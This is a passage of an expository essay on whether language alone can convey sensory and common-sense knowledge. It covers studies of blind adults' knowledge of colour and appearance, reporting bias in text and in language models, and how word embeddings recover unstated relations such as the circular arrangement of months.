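French held that a machine could not share people's associations unless it had shared their experiences. People blind from birth provide a natural experiment on part of that claim. They have human bodies and live human lives, but they have never seen that bananas are yellow or that giraffes are taller than elephants. They have heard and read what sighted people say about such things all their lives, so if they know these facts, they learned them without sight.

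In the 17th century the philosopher John Locke argued that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow and still believe that yellow was a texture. Blind adults do much better than that. They might learn through verbal association, by linking words that people use together or in similar sentences, or through inference from general principles, such as concluding that ostriches have feathers because they are birds. They can also use their other senses. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* calls size and shape "remappable" because people can learn them by touch as well as by sight. Nobody can feel or hear a colour, so colour is the clearest test of what language can teach.

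### Sorting animals by appearance

*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated how often members of each group put the two in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' figures. They also measured how easy each property is to put into words, using an index that rises when sighted people describe their piles with fewer and more similar words.

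| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | One blind person with sighted group | One sighted person with other sighted people | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The blind participants agreed with sighted people least about colour and most about shape. Sighted people described their colour piles in a word or two, such as "white", while their descriptions of shape were long and varied. If blind people mainly remembered sighted people's descriptions, they should have agreed most about colour, which was easiest to describe.

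The blind participants' mistakes suggest that they worked out what animals look like by reasoning. Half of them said that hippos have fur, and 30 percent said that elephants do. Probably nobody had told them this, but it is a sensible guess about a land mammal. More than half also said that sharks have scales, as fish do, while 75 percent of sighted people chose skin. The blind participants were right, since sharks have scales that are too fine to see easily. When asked whether a parrot, an ostrich or a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, and most blind people chose the giraffe, which is the only one that isn't a bird.

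Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people learn from language what kind of animal something is and what that kind looks like, and infer the rest. This inference fails for colour because kind doesn't predict it. For example, polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. Kim and colleagues could not fully rule out an explanation, dating back to Locke, that a sighted person can connect "white" to a remembered sight, while a blind person can only link it to another word.

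The group averages hide a lot of individual uncertainty. Blind and sighted participants' average rankings of 13 animals by size were nearly identical, but individual blind participants' agreement with a separate sighted sample averaged 50 percent, against 81 percent for sighted participants. French's interrogator would therefore often pick a sighted person over a blind one if she asked about animals' looks. A machine could presumably also fail such questions for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

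### Counting words or reasoning

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan, in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, thought that Kim and colleagues had dismissed word statistics too soon. They measured the distances between the animals' names in static word embeddings, which have no built-in machinery for reasoning. These distances partly matched how people had sorted the animals. The match was much weaker for colour than for shape, but the distances still predicted some of the blind participants' colour piles. Lewis and colleagues did the same for verbs of light, such as "twinkle" and "flare". Blind and sighted people's judgments of how similar these verbs are correlated at 0.90. The embeddings correlated at 0.63 with blind people's judgments and 0.59 with sighted people's.

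In reply, Kim, Elli and Bedny (*Inference is key to learning appearance from language*, 2019) agreed that language is probably a key source of this knowledge and disputed only how people learn from it. For every property, blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the embeddings. The embeddings also led to mistakes that no participant made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish.

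The two positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Robins and ostriches have similar numbers in an embedding, so what the program learns about robins partly carries over to ostriches. That is a crude form of inference from kind, and it could also produce the furry hippo. But a person knows that fish don't have feathers, while an embedding has no firm rules, so "goldfish" may end up near "feathers" just because people write about goldfish and parrots as pets.

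Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful*, questioned whether people talk about the things that are easy to describe. They searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for colours applied to the 30 animals. For 23 of the animals, the most frequently mentioned colour was not the typical one, and only a quarter of the colour descriptions were typical. Elephants, for example, were more often called white than grey, since people rarely mention that an elephant is grey. On this view, blind people may learn from descriptions and do badly on colour because the descriptions are misleading. Ostarek and colleagues also called the inference account circular, because blind people must learn what kinds of animals there are from somewhere, probably from speech.

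The charge of circularity seems too strong, because someone can learn that a robin is a bird without hearing what robins look like. The subtitle counts are a bigger problem, although, like PMI-IR's ratings of lawyers, they favour common words, such as "white". PMI would correct for that, but it would still link "panther" with "pink" because of the Pink Panther.

Kim and colleagues replied in *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance* (2019) that the blind participants still named typical colours more often than untypical ones, so they cannot simply have been repeating the most frequent pairing. A listener who hears that a particular crow is white can work out that crows usually aren't, because otherwise there would be little reason to mention it. The result is good evidence that people don't learn just by counting word pairings, but it doesn't show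 that the information is missing from language, since these participants had no other source for it.

### Colours that have a reason

Blind people understand colours better when they can reason about them. In a 2021 study by Kim, Bedny and colleagues, only about half of the blind participants called bananas yellow, while all the sighted ones did. But both groups understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why, according to Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*. They also agreed that two stop signs are more likely to match than two cars, and they reasoned similarly about invented objects.

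Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects would have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and mild painkillers. Only one object in each pair works better with many colours. They compared the estimates of each blind participant and 19 of the sighted people with the average estimates of the other 40 sighted people. The correlation averaged 0.59 for the blind participants and 0.72 for the 19 sighted people.

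Blind and sighted participants both gave more colours to objects that benefit from them, by about the same amount. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention. A sighted participant said the fairy tale books at home were colourful.

Hauptman and colleagues conclude that blind people reason from what the maker of an object wanted. The explanations support this, but a person who had only absorbed word associations would give similar estimates, because objects that benefit from bright colours usually have them, and writers probably use "colourful" more often about children's books than about manuals. The agreement about invented objects is harder to explain by association, because nobody has described their colours.

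### How blue comes to be cold

Blind people also share colour associations that no single object explains. In a study by Saysani and colleagues, 12 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people rated nine colour words on 17 scales, such as cold to hot, unripe to ripe and calm to angry. The blind participants' ratings varied more, but both groups tended to rate red as hot and blue as cold. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age also think red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

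van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021), in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, tried to predict Saysani and colleagues' ratings from text. They used almost the same semantic projection method as Grand and colleagues. With an embedding trained on fiction, a rise of one standard deviation in the text score went with a rise of 0.68 standard deviations in sighted people's ratings and 0.46 in blind people's. Fiction predicted the ratings better than transcripts of speech or a far larger collection of web pages did. Among 100 sighted students, however, those who read more fiction did not have ratings any closer to the fiction-based scores.

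The researchers then removed different kinds of sentences from the fiction and retrained the embedding. The figures for how much text they removed come from van Paridon and Lupyan's later account of the experiment, *Implicit communication of word meaning through co-occurrence*.

| Sentences removed | Share of the text | Effect on the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Those with both a colour and an adjective from the scales | 1% | None measurable |
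| Those with any of the ten words closest in meaning to each adjective | 80% | Clearly worse |
| Those with a word that people named as a link, such as "ice" for blue and cold | 31% | Worst |

Having less text doesn't fully explain the loss in the last row, since removing 80 percent of the text did less damage than removing 31 percent. There were only 242 linking words, which 100 students supplied by naming, for example, something that is both red and fast. So the embedding learned mostly indirectly. Because "blue" occurs with "ice" and "ice" occurs with "cold", "blue" moves towards "cold".

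van Paridon and Lupyan confirmed this by recording how the embedding changed after each sentence of training. Among the thousand sentences that did most to move "blue" towards "cold", 447 contained "cold", 326 contained "hot" and 303 contained "blue", but only a few contained more than one of these words. One of the most influential describes the smell of cold seaside air and mentions no colour at all.

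These experiments show that writing contains enough information to learn the associations, but not that blind people learned them this way. Embeddings of this kind depend mostly on which neighbouring words two words share, so removing the direct pairings was unlikely to matter much, whereas people may well remember hearing that someone's lips were blue with cold. Blind people may also combine language with touch. For example, someone who knows from conversation that the sea is blue can find out that it's cold by swimming in it.

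### Teaching people new associations

A teaching experiment can separate direct from indirect learning because the researcher controls which things appear together. *Stroop effects from newly learned color words* tested direct learning from words alone. German speakers saw invented words paired with German colour words, sometimes correctly and sometimes not, and pressed a button to say whether each pair matched. They received no feedback and saw no colour patches, so they could find the right pairs only by noticing which ones came up most often. The invented words later produced Stroop effects, in which a word that means one colour interferes with naming the different colour of its lettering. Direct co-occurrence in text therefore taught an association strong enough to interfere with a quick response, which is close to what French meant by subcognitive.

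Schoenlein, Mueller and Schloss (2026), in *Color-concept association formation for abstract concepts through higher-order learning*, tested whether people can learn colour associations indirectly. Participants learned that "Nerky" tails belong to aliens called Filks and "Lomby" tails to aliens called Slubs, then saw pictures of Filks in warm colours and Slubs in cool ones. They came to associate Nerky tails with warm colours, although the two had never appeared together. The result was the same when Nerky was the name of a city near the aliens instead of a type of tail. In a longer chain, from emotions to film genres to aliens to colours, people connected the genres with colours but showed no reliable connection between emotions and colours. Schoenlein and colleagues note that more exposure might have produced one.

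The experiments make both routes plausible for people. Participants in the Stroop experiment learned from direct pairings of words, and those in the alien experiment learned across one intermediate step. But the alien experiment used pictures for the colours, so it doesn't show that people can learn a new colour association from indirect text alone. Its participants could also all see, and already knew what warm colours look like.

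### Knowing a colour and using it

Some differences between blind and sighted people are consistent with touch supplying part of the knowledge. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people expressed words through silent gestures. Blind people produced relatively fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects that can't be handled, but the groups did not differ for objects that can be handled.

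People can also know a fact when asked without it affecting their other judgments. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. This partly supports French, because for these participants "yellow" seems to have been a fact they could report about bananas rather than a subcognitive association. Language models had a similar weakness when they listed properties unprompted.

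### A machine that has only text

The evidence from people blind from birth shows that a person can learn associations with colour without ever seeing it. It doesn't show that a machine with no senses could do the same, because blind people learn language while also experiencing touch, warmth, hunger and other people's company. Having been a child, for example, helps a person guess that a children's book is colourful.

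Hauptman and colleagues asked the same questions of a version of GPT-4 that they describe as trained only on text, though Qihui Xu and colleagues counted GPT-4 as trained on images too. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of individual blind people and 0.50 with those of sighted people, so it did nearly as well as the blind participants. Hauptman and colleagues also compared the differences within each pair of objects, such as how many more colours the fairy tale book has than the manual. On this measure GPT-4's correlation was 0.60 with blind people but only 0.23 with sighted people, which might mean that learners who depend on language resemble each other. With only 30 pairs, though, the gap could partly be chance. GPT-4's estimate for scrapbooking tape was also far too high, the kind of isolated error an interrogator would look for.

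A text-only machine reads far more than a blind person. GPT-4 gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls, although smaller models sometimes choose an unusual colour over the typical one. So arbitrary colour facts, which blind people often lack, are a poor way to show that a large model has learned only from text. Questions about the other senses are probably better, since a blind person would answer them easily and models have been weak at rating touch and bodily action. Unfamiliar colour metaphors may also work. Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?* reports that ChatGPT handled "very pink party" better than "burgundy meeting".

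*How important is language for human-like intelligence* (2026) argues that a sufficiently powerful learner exposed to language will recover many of the concepts and causal structures behind human thought. The evidence from blind people fits this claim better for causes and kinds, such as why stop signs are the same color and which animals have feathers, than for surface details, such as whether bears or cows are larger. Sighted people agree with one another about these details, but blind people often do not, even after a lifetime of conversation.

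## How often things are written and how often they happen

In film and television subtitles, people call elephants white more often than grey. This finding came up in the dispute about what blind people learn from language, but it illustrates a more general objection to inferring common sense from text, probably the strongest one. People write what seems worth saying, so how often a statement appears in print may be a poor guide to how often it is true. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) called this mismatch reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*.

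### Murder and breathing

Researchers usually illustrate the bias by noting that "people murder" is a more common phrase than "people breathe". Gordon and Van Durme themselves used slightly different evidence, counting single words and short phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

| Commoner in text | Count | Rarer in text | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 | breathed | 725,034 |
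| was late | 368,922 | was on time | 23,997 |
| won the race | 66,011 | lost the race | 10,430 |
| my, your, his or her eye(s) | 18,455,030 | my, your, his or her spleen | 47,216 |

Most races have more losers than winners, and nearly everyone has a spleen.

Whether murder or breathing is counted more often depends on the method. Gordon and Van Durme also used a program called Knext, which turns sentences into general claims such as "a person may have eyes". It extracted breathing 41,215 times and murder only 16,890 times, partly because it discarded mentions of murder that didn't include a victim. Both methods still greatly understate how much more common breathing is. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) estimates from US statistics that a person breathes 23,040 times a day and that one death in 229 is a murder. Over an average lifetime, that makes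 breathing about 150 billion times as common as being murdered.

### Why people leave out the obvious

Gordon and Van Durme gave two causes. One is a rule of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity, which is to be as informative as necessary and no more. Someone who hears "sheep" already pictures a white one, so "white" adds nothing, and speakers mostly mention the colour when the sheep is black. In the same way, people mention a blue pencil or a man with one leg. ("Black sheep" gets extra counts because it also means a disreputable relative.)

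The other cause is that people write about what interests them. Reports of a forest fire give the number of homes destroyed and people killed, but seldom the number of chipmunks killed. People mention important things even when they are unsurprising, and they leave out unusual things that don't matter, such as a scratch on someone's left bicep. So the counts can't be corrected by assuming that text always exaggerates rare things. Brown hair is more common than red hair and is mentioned more often (594,997 times to 382,989), but red hair's share of the mentions is far larger than its share of the population. The bias also changes with the kind of writing, since sports pages and encyclopedias leave out different things.

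Some facts are so basic that hardly anyone states them, for example that people can't walk through walls. So when a text doesn't mention something, it may be because it is obvious, rare or impossible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) shows that language models' predictions do not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones.

### From mentions to a crash rate

Gordon and Van Durme's figures for crashes in the United States in 2006 show how the error affects a calculation. Suppose a program has data on how far Americans travel by car, motorcycle and plane, and on how many car crashes they have, and is used to estimate the other crash rates from web text.

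1. The text mentions car crashes 1,748,832 times, and there were 4,341,688 of them, so each mention stands for about 2.48 crashes.
2. The text mentions plane crashes 603,933 times. At the same rate, that makes about 1.5 million plane crashes.
3. Planes covered 6,619 million miles, so the program estimates one crash every 4,400 miles, which is less than a return trip between New York and Los Angeles.

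There were actually 83 plane crashes, one for every 80 million miles.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash | True miles per crash | Estimated miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 | 387,562 | 387,562 (sets the scale) |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 | 122,209 | 18,600 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 | 79,746,988 | 4,400 |

The safest of the three comes out as the most dangerous. (The mentions cover crashes from all years and countries, but that is part of the problem, because people go on writing about a plane crash for decades.)

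A larger collection of the same kind of text would not help. If an event makes up a share $p_i$ of all events, and each occurrence leads to $r_i$ mentions on average, then as the collection grows its share of the mentions approaches

$$\frac{p_i\,r_i}{\sum_j p_j\,r_j}$$

This equals $p_i$ only if every kind of event gets the same number of mentions per occurrence. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the collection, so more text reduces only the random error, which is about 0.13 percent for 603,933 independent mentions. Ten times as many mentions would reduce it to about 0.04 percent, but the plane estimate would still be wrong by a factor of 18,000.

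Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares 15 causes' shares of deaths in the United States in 2023 with their shares of coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 percent of these deaths but got 7 percent of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people, the factor was over 18,000. This figure is somewhat inflated because the article count included terrorism abroad and the death count did not.

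In the methodology document, Acisu (2025) describes repeating the count with more than 200 American news sources. Cancer and COVID-19 got more coverage than in the three original outlets, and terrorism got slightly less. But the shares of coverage were still much closer to those in the three outlets than to each cause's share of deaths.

### What early language models made of it

A language model does more than count words, so it might correct for what writers omit. Shwartz and Choi tested this on three models from 2018 and 2019: BERT and RoBERTa, which guess a missing word, and GPT-2, which continues a text. They gave the models openings such as "The person is" and compared the models' scores for 20 actions with how often each action happens in a lifetime.

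BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa all scored being murdered above breathing, by factors of 2.5, 4.6 and 9.7. In phrase counts from the web, the factor was 8.5. Over the whole list, the models' proportions were further from reality than the phrase counts were. Shwartz and Choi measured this with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of proportions are identical. It was 2.94 for the phrase counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for BERT and GPT-2. These overall figures are less reliable than the murder example, because more than half of the "real" events are thoughts, estimated by assuming 50,000 a day.

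Shwartz and Choi also had GPT-2 predict what would happen after an event. When a man turned on a faucet, one version predicted that water would gush out of the sink, but the same version, using a different method of choosing words, predicted that the man's blood would spray everywhere. When a man received a parking ticket, it predicted that he would be arrested. People have little reason to write a story in which the water simply runs, so stories in which something goes wrong are overrepresented in the text used to train such models.

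### Yellow bananas

Colour is a simpler test because most people agree on the answers. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is much more frequent than "yellow banana". In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik and colleagues (2021) collected people's judgments of the colours of 521 common objects and compared them with the colours in text and in language models' predictions. The models matched people's judgments no better than simple counts of the colour words that came before each object's name.

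A year later, larger models gave a different result. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested models with up to 540 billion parameters on the same objects, using the prompt "It is known that most bananas have the color". The table shows how often the top answer was right for the 198 objects that have one typical colour, such as carrots.

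| Source of the answer | Prompt alone | After five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Colour words before the noun in books | 43.9% | – |
| RoBERTa | 42.9% | – |
| GPT-3, smallest version | 20.2% | 19.7% |
| GPT-3, largest version | 71.2% | 82.3% |
| PaLM, largest version | 53.0% | 80.8% |

Liu and colleagues examined ten of the largest PaLM's errors and found only one clear mistake, red picnic baskets. The others came from ambiguous questions or from the way the dataset was built. As GPT-3 grew, its answers for all 521 objects first moved towards the book counts and then slightly away from them, while its correlation with people's judgments rose from 0.25 to 0.62. So the early failures were mostly due to the models being small, and ordinary text did contain the typical colours. Liu and colleagues couldn't say exactly where in the text the models found them. The models may have picked up longer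 descriptions that a count of neighbouring words misses, or learned that "most" calls for the usual colour.

By 2026, a model's preference for an object's typical colour could be a problem. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) is about using one model to put another's internal representations into words. Its colour test uses objects for which the model picks the usual colour whichever option comes first, and checks whether the model can still report an unusual colour when the representation contains one.

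### Asking for a word and asking for a probability

The five worked examples raised PaLM's score by 28 percentage points without adding any facts about the objects, which suggests that much of the remaining error came from how the model interpreted the request. Wagner and Abend (2025) give a general reason to expect this in *Express Your Doubts*, arguing that the probability a model gives to a word is not an estimate of how often the corresponding event happens.

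Their example is a biased coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. A model that continues a story about the coin should output "heads" as often as writers do, which might be 80 percent of the time if they favour heads. A model that has to predict the next toss should output "heads" every time, since that guess is right most often. Only a model that has to give the probability of heads should output 60 percent.

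On this view, Shwartz and Choi partly penalised the models for predicting text well. They acknowledged that the models' scores aren't frequencies, but researchers often used such scores to judge plausibility. A model that gives "murdered" a high probability after "The person is" may be correctly predicting what writers say next, and may still answer correctly when asked how often people breathe.

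Better questions don't remove the influence of frequency altogether. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested whether models can judge if one statement follows from another. The models tended to be right when word frequencies favoured the correct answer and made more mistakes otherwise. Further training on such judgments strengthened the pattern.

The bias can also come back through what a model reads before it answers. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) examines cases where more news makes a language model's forecasts less accurate. One of its prompts warns the model that most questions of this kind resolve as "no" and that news coverage of a possibility doesn't make it likely.

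### Captions, and whether scale is enough

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of scale, and it concerns models that learn from captioned pictures. The researchers expected caption writers to leave out where things are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or after. For example, someone posting a photo of a crowd writes "at the game today!" without mentioning that it shows 37 people.

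Researchers searched for relevant words in LAION, a collection of about two billion web images with captions, and checked samples by hand to estimate how many captions really described the things they were looking for. Then they tested models on multiple-choice questions that people get right essentially every time. OpenCLIP models learn only from such captions, by matching them to images.

| Skill | Share of LAION captions | Guessing | Small OpenCLIP | Larger OpenCLIP | OpenAI's o1 |
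|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1% | 25% | 30.6% | 26.0% | 97.6% |
| Counting | 1.7% | 11.1% | 43.4% | 60.0% | 88.2% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 25% | 11.5% | 13.2% | 64.7% |
| Before or after | 0.2% | 50% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 97.0% |

By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2 percent of the captions. The negation scores are below chance because the models tend to ignore the "not".

Across 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on 80 million to two billion images, more computation did not improve scores on position or before-and-after, and improved them very little on negation. It did improve counting, but the trend implied that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Adding translated captions from other languages lowered scores on three of the four skills, so speakers of other languages seem to leave the same things out of their captions.

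This is good evidence that more captions won't fix the problem, as the formula for mentions would predict. It is much weaker evidence about scale in general. o1, a 2024 model that is now well out of date, did far better than any OpenCLIP model. Kamath and colleagues note that they can't tell how much of that came from scale and how much from deliberate data collection, because its developers don't publish the details. The result is also compatible with Liu and colleagues' success on colours. Books and web pages include recipes, instructions, arguments and school exercises, where people have reasons to count things and to say what comes first, which they rarely have when writing captions.

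### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to ask people directly, as Paik and colleagues did. But they covered only one property of 521 objects, and French's objection to typing in associations by hand applies here too, since nobody can poll people about everything. As a compromise, Gordon and Van Durme suggested having programs find common claims in text and crowd-workers rate how often those claims are true. With either method, a model that learns from the answers is no longer evidence about what ordinary writing contains.

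Another remedy is to tell writers what to include. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. With the wording from an older project, 2 percent of captions contained a negation and 2 percent mentioned before or after. With instructions that asked for four kinds of information, including these two, the figures rose to 52 and 44 percent. Asking for one kind did not bring out the others, and requiring longer captions only produced more of what people already mentioned, so this remedy requires knowing in advance what is missing.

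The researchers could not afford to collect a full training set this way, but a trial gave a modest gain. They trained an existing model further on 26,000 examples, 39 percent of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent, compared with 50.7 percent after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

Comparing words with a suitable baseline is easy. PMI corrects for how common each word is, and subtracting one end of a scale from the other removes whatever affects both ends equally. Neither corrects for people's reluctance to mention the obvious, because that reluctance depends on the combination of words. "Yellow" and "banana" are both common words, but people seldom see a reason to use them together. A comparison works well only when both things are mentioned about equally often per occurrence, and a researcher often can't check this without the real figures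 that the text was supposed to replace.

Gordon and Van Durme also proposed inferring what is normal from what sentences imply. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. These sentences are too rare for simple pattern searches to find many. Shwartz and Choi instead built such sentences from templates for a set of questions about causes and effects, and had language models score how plausible each one was. This usually lowered the models' accuracy on the questions, because they failed to account for the negation. For example, they rated it plausible that a cook who had run out of onions would, surprisingly, not have watering eyes. Those models are old, so the idea is worth trying again with current ones.

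Wagner and Abend's remedy is to ask the model to state a probability in words or numbers. This is easy to do, but it depends on the model having inferred the real frequency from biased text. They concede that stated probabilities are often inaccurate, though more accurate than those researchers derive from word probabilities.

### Which questions suffer most

Reporting bias most affects questions about absolute frequency, such as how often planes crash, and about defaults, such as what colour a sheep is. People tend to leave out defaults because they are the usual answer. Comparisons are less affected, as long as people write about both things in similar ways. For example, motorcycles and cars are both road vehicles, and the text estimate correctly makes motorcycles more dangerous per mile, although it puts the risk at 21 times that of cars when it is really about three times. The same method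 wrongly makes planes more dangerous than cars.

That may be why semantic projection did well on the danger of animals, which all belong to one category, and why PMI-IR rated cows as more intelligent than Americans. Most of French's questions ask for comparisons or ratings within a short list, so the bias is less of a problem for them than for a question like "How many of the people you pass today will be breathing?" Small models would have done badly on questions of that kind, and an interrogator in 2020 could have used them to tell a model from a person.

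French's test compares a machine with people, who have also read the news. According to Our World in Data, a third of Americans who often follow local crime news are extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with a tenth of those who rarely do. Worried people may simply read more about crime, but in 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said crime was rising, although it fell a lot over that period. People are also often more anxious about flying than driving. If the interrogator asks how frightening each is, a machine that has absorbed this bias might give a more human answer than one that has memorised the accident statistics.

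## How unstated facts can be recovered from indirect word counts

People rarely write that December is like January, because readers already know it. But they often write about snow and skiing, and those words appear near both months much more than near July. A program that compares words by all their neighbours can therefore find a connection that no sentence states. Even when reporting bias keeps a fact out of direct counts, the fact may still be recoverable from the text.

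### Two months that never appear together

Suppose that in some collection of text no window contains two different months. PMI for a pair that never co-occurs is minus infinity, so a researcher enters 0 instead, the score of two unrelated words. The other scores here are also invented:

| | December | January | July | ski | snow | beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
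| January | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| July | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 |

The full table also has rows for "ski", "snow" and "beach". They repeat the same scores, since "ski" is as strongly associated with "December" as "December" is with "ski". Pairs such as "ski" and "snow" have a score of 0.

The cells that link months directly give no reason to think that December is closer to January than to July. But the rows for December and January are identical, and the row for July has the opposite signs. (In real text, the rows of the two winter months would only be similar.)

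An embedding uses this because it has too few numbers to copy the table. In the extreme case, each word gets one number, and the product of two words' numbers should come as close as possible to their score. The total squared error is smallest when December, January, "ski" and "snow" get 1, and July and "beach" get −1. December times "ski" is then 1, which is below the 2 in the table but has the right sign. December times January is also 1, although the table has 0 there. Both months need the same sign as "ski", which makes their product positive, so the program can't fit the seasonal words without also linking the two months.

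The idea goes back at least to *A Solution to Plato's Problem* (1997), in which Landauer and Dumais argued that latent semantic analysis (LSA) builds up global knowledge indirectly from local co-occurrence. They reported that LSA learned English vocabulary at about the rate schoolchildren do. Recent work has derived what shape the recovered knowledge should take.

### Why the months form a circle

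Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from a score that is close to PMI:

$$M^\star_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ co-occur, and $P_iP_j$ is what it would be if they were independent. The top of the fraction is the excess over chance, and the bottom is the average of the real and the chance figures. The two measures agree well for moderate associations and part company at the extremes (PMI here uses natural logarithms, which only changes its scale):

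| How often the pair occurs, relative to chance | Normalised score $M^\star$ | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −2 | minus infinity |
| Half as often | −0.67 | −0.69 |
| As often | 0 | 0 |
| Twice as often | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 100 times as often ("bread" and "butter" in the earlier example) | 1.96 | 4.61 |

The normalised score always lies between −2 and 2, so two words that never occur together still get a finite score, and a rare chance pairing like "ramekin" and "butter" scores only slightly higher than "bread" and "butter".

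A mathematician can split any symmetric table like this one into a sum of simple patterns, called components. Each component $\mu$ gives every word a score $\phi_\mu$ and has an overall weight $\lambda_\mu$:

$$M^\star_{ij}=\sum_\mu \lambda_\mu\,\phi_\mu(i)\,\phi_\mu(j)$$

The embedding keeps only the components with the largest weights. Word $i$'s number for component $\mu$ is $\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}\,\phi_\mu(i)$. In the table of months and seasonal words, the largest component has a weight of 6 and gives each word a score of plus or minus $1/\sqrt6$, which is where the 1s and −1s came from. Programs like word2vec read through text and adjust the words' numbers a little at a time, without building such a table. Karkada and other colleagues showed in 2025 that this gives approximately the same result.

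The circle comes from a regularity in how people mention months. In Wikipedia, the association between two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year, so January and March are about as closely associated as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. A smaller invented example with four seasons shows what follows from it. Let a season score 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with the opposite season:

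| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| spring | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| summer | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| autumn | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

This table has only two components, so two numbers per word reproduce it exactly: (1, 0) for winter, (0, 1) for spring, (−1, 0) for summer and (0, −1) for autumn. Winter and summer give 1 × (−1) + 0 × 0 = −1, and winter and spring give 0, both matching the table. When plotted, the four points are evenly spaced around a circle in calendar order.

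For twelve months, the components are waves that rise and fall as the year goes round. If the association fades exponentially with the interval, month $i$'s numbers are approximately

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{12}}\,\bigl[a_1\cos \pi x_i,\; a_1\sin \pi x_i,\; a_2\cos 2\pi x_i,\; a_2\sin 2\pi x_i,\dots\bigr],\qquad a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

where $x_i$ runs from −1 to 1 over the year and $\sigma$ measures how slowly the association fades. The first two numbers place the months on a circle. The next two go round twice a year and have less influence, because $a_n$ shrinks as $n$ grows. With $\sigma=1$, $a_2$ is about half of $a_1$. They bend the circle into a saddle, which Karkada and colleagues compare to a Pringle.

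The embeddings that Karkada and colleagues derived from Wikipedia show this circle, as do the internal representations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. "May" falls out of place in the static embedding because it is also a common verb, so the researchers left it out when they calculated the plane of the circle. Years don't repeat in a cycle, so the same reasoning predicts an open curve for them. The Wikipedia years form an open curve with kinks at the two world wars, because articles about the wars mention those years together more often than the time between them alone would predict.

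*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) repeats the test on a much smaller sample of Wikipedia, about 17 million words. The months' predicted and measured positions agreed at a cosine of 0.96, compared with an average of 0.35 after shuffling the month names. The 0.96 result counted "may" only where it seemed to be a month, for example next to a number, which excluded about 84 percent of the word's occurrences. Without this rule, the agreement was 0.90.

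The proofs cover only static embeddings, and Gemma is much more complicated. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) partly explains why the same shapes appear in Gemma. Language models update each word's representation using the words around it, in a step called attention. The average effect of that step correlates strongly with co-occurrence counts, so the counts keep influencing the representation as it passes through the network.

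### Deleting the direct evidence

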